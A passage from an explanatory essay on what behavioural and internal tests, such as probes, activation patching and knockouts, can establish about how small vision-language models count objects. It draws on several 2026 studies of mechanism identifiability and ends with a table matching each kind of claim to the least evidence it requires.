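Asking more questions does reduce sampling error, which is a separate problem. Suppose a model's accuracy is either 70 or 50 percent. Each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of 70 percent by 1.4, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.6. If the true accuracy is 70 percent, the log odds grow by an average of $0.7\ln 1.4 + 0.3\ln 0.6 = 0.082$ per question. At that rate, it takes about 36 questions to go from even odds to 20 to 1.

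Two mechanisms can agree on the inputs tested so far but differ on others. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) discuss this problem for AI agents in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*. In their terms, a score fails to identify a property if two systems can have the same score but differ in the property. The remedy is a second test whose result differs whenever the property does. They cite an experiment on walking robots in which simple oscillators, which ignore the robot's sensors, did about as well as trained controllers on standard benchmarks. Adding noise to the sensors made the trained controllers much worse but did not affect the oscillators. This revealed which controllers used the sensors, which repeating the benchmarks would not have done.

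### Seven out of twenty, twice

A researcher shows a small model 20 pictures and asks how many objects each contains. The model gets 7 right with the pictures and 7 right without them. A score of 7 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 18 to 57 percent, and the totals can match even if removing the pictures makes some answers right and others wrong, so the researcher reads the individual answers. The model answered "two" every time in both conditions, and it scored 7 because seven of the pictures show two objects.

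Another 2,000 questions could confirm that the model nearly always says "two", but they wouldn't explain why. At least four faults could produce these 40 answers. The encoder may lose the count, so its vectors no longer distinguish two objects from six. The projector may lose it, for example when it merges neighbouring vectors into a single image token. The language model may not read the count, even though the image tokens contain it. Or the output format may hide it, for example if the prompt says "Answer with a number, for example 2" and the model copies the 2 even though it would have counted correctly without the example.

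The faults predict different results for four further tests:

| Fault | Probe on encoder output | Probe on image tokens | Number probabilities at the last position | Score without the sample number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder loses the count | Fails | Fails | Don't follow the count | Unchanged |
| Projector loses the count | Works | Fails | Don't follow the count | Unchanged |
| Language model doesn't read it | Works | Works | Don't follow the count | Unchanged |
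| Output format hides it | Works | Works | Follow the count | Rises |

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the count may be there in a form that the probe can't extract. Later stages receive the picture only through the encoder, so if a probe fails on the encoder's output but another succeeds at a later stage, the encoder's output must have contained the count. Something close to this happened with PaliGemma 2 in the study by Alghisi and colleagues. Concluding that the encoder lost the count therefore requires probes to fail at every later stage too, including probes more flexible than a linear one. The same applies to the projector. In Qwen3-VL, some encoder features also bypass the first layer's image tokens and enter the language model a little later, so a failed probe on those tokens alone could wrongly suggest that the projector lost the count.

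The probabilities of the number words distinguish the last two faults. If "six" becomes more probable relative to "five" whenever the picture shows six objects, the count is reaching the output, even though "two" is always the most probable answer. The researcher then removes the sample number from the prompt and checks whether the score rises, as mini-LLaVA's did after a prompt change.

In a fifth possible pattern, the probabilities follow the count but no change of format improves the score. The language prior may then be outweighing the visual evidence, as it seems to do for animals with an extra leg, or the output layer may not turn the count into the right word. The table also applies only if the model has a single fault. A model could have both an encoder that blurs large counts and a language model that fails to use small ones, and the researcher would then have to run the tests separately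 for each count.

### Passing a swap test

A second model looks much better. The researcher gives it 20 pairs of dot pictures, each pair differing by only one dot, and it gives the right count for all 40.

This perfect score shows that the picture influences the answer, but not which route the information took. The two imaginary models in "Exchanging hidden states between two images", one relying mainly on the image tokens and the other on the question tokens, would both pass this test with any pictures. Swapping the picture changes the count in both groups of tokens together. Telling the models apart requires the two groups to hold different counts, which only happens with patching.

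The same problem arises with real models. Salazar and colleagues found that listing the allowed answers in the prompt changed which tokens could alter Qwen3-VL-4B's answer, although the model had answered correctly with or without the list.

### Equal accuracy with different circuits

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) develop this argument into a theory of what experiments can establish. Their paper is an unreviewed preprint, and they test small artificial networks and text models but no vision-language model.

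One of its examples is a pair of tiny networks. In the first, four units read one another, and each turns on if an odd number of its inputs are on, with occasional random errors. In the second, the units form a chain in which each copies the one before it, also with errors. He and colleagues chose the error rates so that the output two steps after the input has exactly the same probabilities in both networks, so an experimenter who only sets the input and reads that output can never tell which network it is. Recording one unit in the middle gives odds of 20 to 1 for one network over the other after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

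The general condition uses a quantity called information distance. Let $\theta$ be the real mechanism and $\theta'$ any mechanism for which the researcher's claim would be false. The researcher can take several actions $a$, such as showing a picture or patching an attention head, and spends a share $w_a$ of the trials on each. Then

$$D^{*} = \max_{w}\; \inf_{\theta'}\; \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P_\theta^{a} \,\|\, P_{\theta'}^{a}\right)$$

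KL is the average evidence that one trial gives for $\theta$ over $\theta'$. The formula uses the rival mechanism that is hardest to rule out and the division of trials that works best against it. A finite experiment can certify a claim exactly when $D^{*}$ is above zero. With an error rate of $\alpha$, certification takes at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/D^{*}$ trials on average.

Both problems from the start of this section fit the formula. To test the claim that a model's accuracy exceeds 50 percent when it is actually 70 percent, $D^{*}$ is 0.082, and certifying the claim at a 5 percent error rate takes at least 36 questions on average. For the claim that the count takes the direct route, $D^{*}$ is zero if a text-mediated mechanism could give the same answer probabilities and the researcher only shows pictures and reads answers. Patching can raise $D^{*}$ above zero because it adds an action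 whose results differ under the two mechanisms.

Looking inside only part of a model can also leave its mechanism undetermined. In networks where one unit was never recorded, He and colleagues found very different mechanisms that produced identical data. The experiments by Salazar and colleagues have a similar gap at the template tokens.

He and colleagues then trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each to track whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones so far. All 30 were right 100 percent of the time. To find each network's circuit, they patched in every possible set of hidden units from a run on another sequence and looked for the smallest set that switched the answer more than 90 percent of the time. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

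They repeated this with six text models that have the architecture of GPT-2 small. The models had to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that occurs only once. Accuracy was between 98.9 and 99.8 percent. The original GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, and the other five models needed two. Those five share a training recipe that differs from the original's, which could explain the difference. But with a stricter threshold of 95 percent, even models that differ only in their random starting point needed different numbers of heads, two or three.

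These comparisons support a weaker conclusion than the pair of tiny networks does. Networks with equal accuracy can differ in confidence or in how they handle other inputs, so a more detailed test of their answers might distinguish some of them. The size of a circuit also depends on the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90 percent, and the best pair of units switches the answer 91 percent of the time in one network and 89 percent in another. The first network then has a circuit of two units and the second has a larger one, although the two networks may work almost identically. In one of the text models, the circuit size at the 95 percent threshold went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed.

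The researchers also tested claims about seven newer language models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, a range that covers the language parts of most small vision-language models. They certified 220 of 223 claims, almost all of which set an upper limit on the number of attention heads needed. Three Qwen2.5 models named countries' capitals with at least 99.9 percent accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models needed exactly three, so the number of heads didn't rise or fall steadily with model size.

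Internal tests also have sampling errors. When the researchers estimated success rates from 100 prompts and accepted any set above the threshold, they accepted claims 38 percent of the time that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, the rate was still 16 percent.

### What answers can rule out

A model's answers can refute a proposed mechanism whenever the mechanism predicts a different answer. If a model outputs "two" when asked how many legs a three-legged bird in a picture has, it didn't get that answer by correctly counting the legs in the picture. This conclusion doesn't require examining the hidden states.

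Well-chosen edits to an image can narrow down the remaining explanations for a model's answers. Suppose a model counts dots correctly, and a researcher wants to know whether it responds to their number, their total area or how widely they are spread. Enlarging the dots changes the area but not the number or spread. Moving them apart changes only the spread. Adding a dot inside the group and shrinking the others to compensate changes the number but not the area or spread. A model that responds to number should change its answer only after the third edit. If it also changes its answer after the first, the total area or the size of each dot is affecting it.

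These edits show which property of the picture determines the answer, but usually not where in the model the information travels. An exception is when the question comes before the picture, because the causal mask then prevents the question tokens from receiving any information from the image. A model that still counts correctly in this order doesn't need the question tokens to carry the count. It might use the template tokens that follow the picture instead. It might also use a different route when the picture comes first, so the result applies only to the order tested. The inference works because the architecture has already excluded some rival mechanisms, which leaves fewer $\theta'$ to rule out in the formula above.

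Cherep and colleagues go further and argue that testing behaviour should be a science of its own. They consider research on model internals complementary, but say its findings are hard to translate into descriptions of behaviour that hold across settings. They write about agents that act over many steps, and they argue for a research programme without testing it. Their point still applies to counting. If patching on three-dot and five-dot pictures suggests an account of how a model counts, that account should also predict which ordinary pictures the model gets wrong. If it doesn't, it may hold only for the pictures used to find it.

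Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, argue that correct answers on a test set can't identify the mechanism behind them, and that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one. A model that answers "two" for every picture may still be able to count when asked in another way. According to the survey, though, behavioural tests also help to validate internal findings, and finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour.

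The two positions differ less than they seem to, because most of the internal experiments in the earlier sections also measure answers. Researchers call a patch effective because it changes the answer, and a knockout harmful because it lowers accuracy. A probe doesn't need the model's answers, so it can detect information that the model never uses. Unlike an ordinary behavioural test, patching can create internal states that no picture would produce.

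### Results that depend on the intervention

Internal experiments are ambiguous in their own way, because the result can depend on what the researcher substitutes for the removed part. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured this in models of the fly's visual system. The models have 64 cell types, wired according to maps of the real brain, and their makers trained them to estimate motion in films. Fifty trained versions share this wiring plan.

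In ten of them, Dhawan disabled each of the 604 kinds of connection in turn and measured how much the estimate of motion changed. He could then check a popular shortcut, edge attribution patching, which estimates all these effects from the model's gradients without disabling anything. In the main test, he disabled a connection by replacing its signal with its average over other moving patterns. When he used the shortcut to estimate the effects of the same replacement, its ranking of the connections had a correlation of 0.872 with the measured ranking. When he used it to estimate the effects of setting the signal to zero, the correlation was 0.126. Both versions still identified the 20 most important connections well, so the mismatch mainly distorted the sizes of the effects.

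A poor choice of replacement can produce a circuit that couldn't work by itself. Dhawan also replaced signals with their average over the film he was testing. A search then found small sets of connections, typically four or five, that seemed to reproduce the model's behaviour in 16 of 20 cases. Only 3 of those sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output. The averages had carried information about the film into the supposedly disabled parts.

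A researcher can easily make the same mistake with image tokens by overwriting them all with the average of that picture's tokens. The average may still encode the count, for the reason given in "Reading counts from hidden states". Using an average over many other pictures avoids this.

The results also differed between the trained versions. Dhawan started from a core of 21 cell types and added others one by one until the motion-detecting cells regained most of their normal tuning. The search succeeded within 15 additions in 25 of the 50 trained versions. He then checked six of the successful sets for responses of roughly normal strength, and only two passed. He concludes that a claim about mechanism should name the kind of model, the intervention, the units that make up the circuit and the trained version. This is one study of an unusual architecture, but most of the vision-language experiments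 described above used a single trained version of each model.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing this research with neuroscience. They point out that the outcome of activation patching can change with how the researcher corrupts the input and measures success. Qwen3-VL-4B's results on the recognition task, for example, depended on whether the researchers patched into a run on noise or on another ordinary picture.

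Hu and colleagues also distinguish the claim that a part matters from the claim that it does a particular job. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but after permanent damage to the region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions that depend on its input, so the immediate effect exaggerates the region's own contribution. An attention knockout can exaggerate a contribution in the same way, or understate it when other parts of the model compensate. To show that a part does a particular job, Hu and colleagues recommend predicting which later states should change and when, and which should stay the same.

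### Matching claims to evidence

Researchers often word their findings more strongly than their methods allow. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. They sorted both the methods and the wording into three levels: association, the average effect of a change, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Joshi and colleagues call the study a pilot, and the count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some papers may use loosely.

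They also distinguish a sufficient part from a necessary one. If patching a set of heads changes the answer, those heads are sufficient to change it under the conditions tested, but other heads might also change it. They place necessity at the third level, which they consider very hard to reach. This seems too pessimistic for a fixed network that always picks its most likely word, since a researcher can rerun the same input with the part disabled and see whether the answer changes. The rerun doesn't show whether a different replacement for the disabled part would give the same result, or whether the finding holds for other inputs.

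The table lists the minimum evidence required for each kind of claim about a counting model. Every test also needs enough questions to keep sampling error small compared with the effect.

| Claim | Least evidence required | Are answers enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The image influences the answer | One pair of images with the same question and different answers, which stay the same when the inputs are repeated | Yes |
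| The image improves accuracy | A paired comparison on the same questions with and without the image, with an interval above zero | Yes |
| The answer follows the number of objects | Edits that change the number but not area, size or spread, and edits that do the reverse | Yes |
| The image has little effect on accuracy | An interval for the difference that lies entirely within a margin chosen in advance | Yes |
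| The count is present at a position | A probe that works on new pictures and clearly beats control labels and an untrained model | No |
| The encoder or projector loses the count | Flexible probes that fail right after that part and at every later stage; for the projector, also one that works before it | No |
| The model uses the count at a position | Patching from another picture that moves the answer to that picture's count, with a control for other differences between the pictures | No |
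| The direct route determines the answer | Answers that follow the image tokens when all the text tokens before the last position hold a different count | No |
| The model needs a certain connection | A fall in accuracy when it is blocked, larger than for control blocks and present with more than one kind of replacement | No |
| A head does a particular job | Correct advance predictions of which later states change after patching and which don't | No |
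| A circuit is the smallest one | Tests showing that it is sufficient and that every smaller set of parts isn't | No |
| Small models in general work this way | The same result in several model families and in several training runs of the same model | No |
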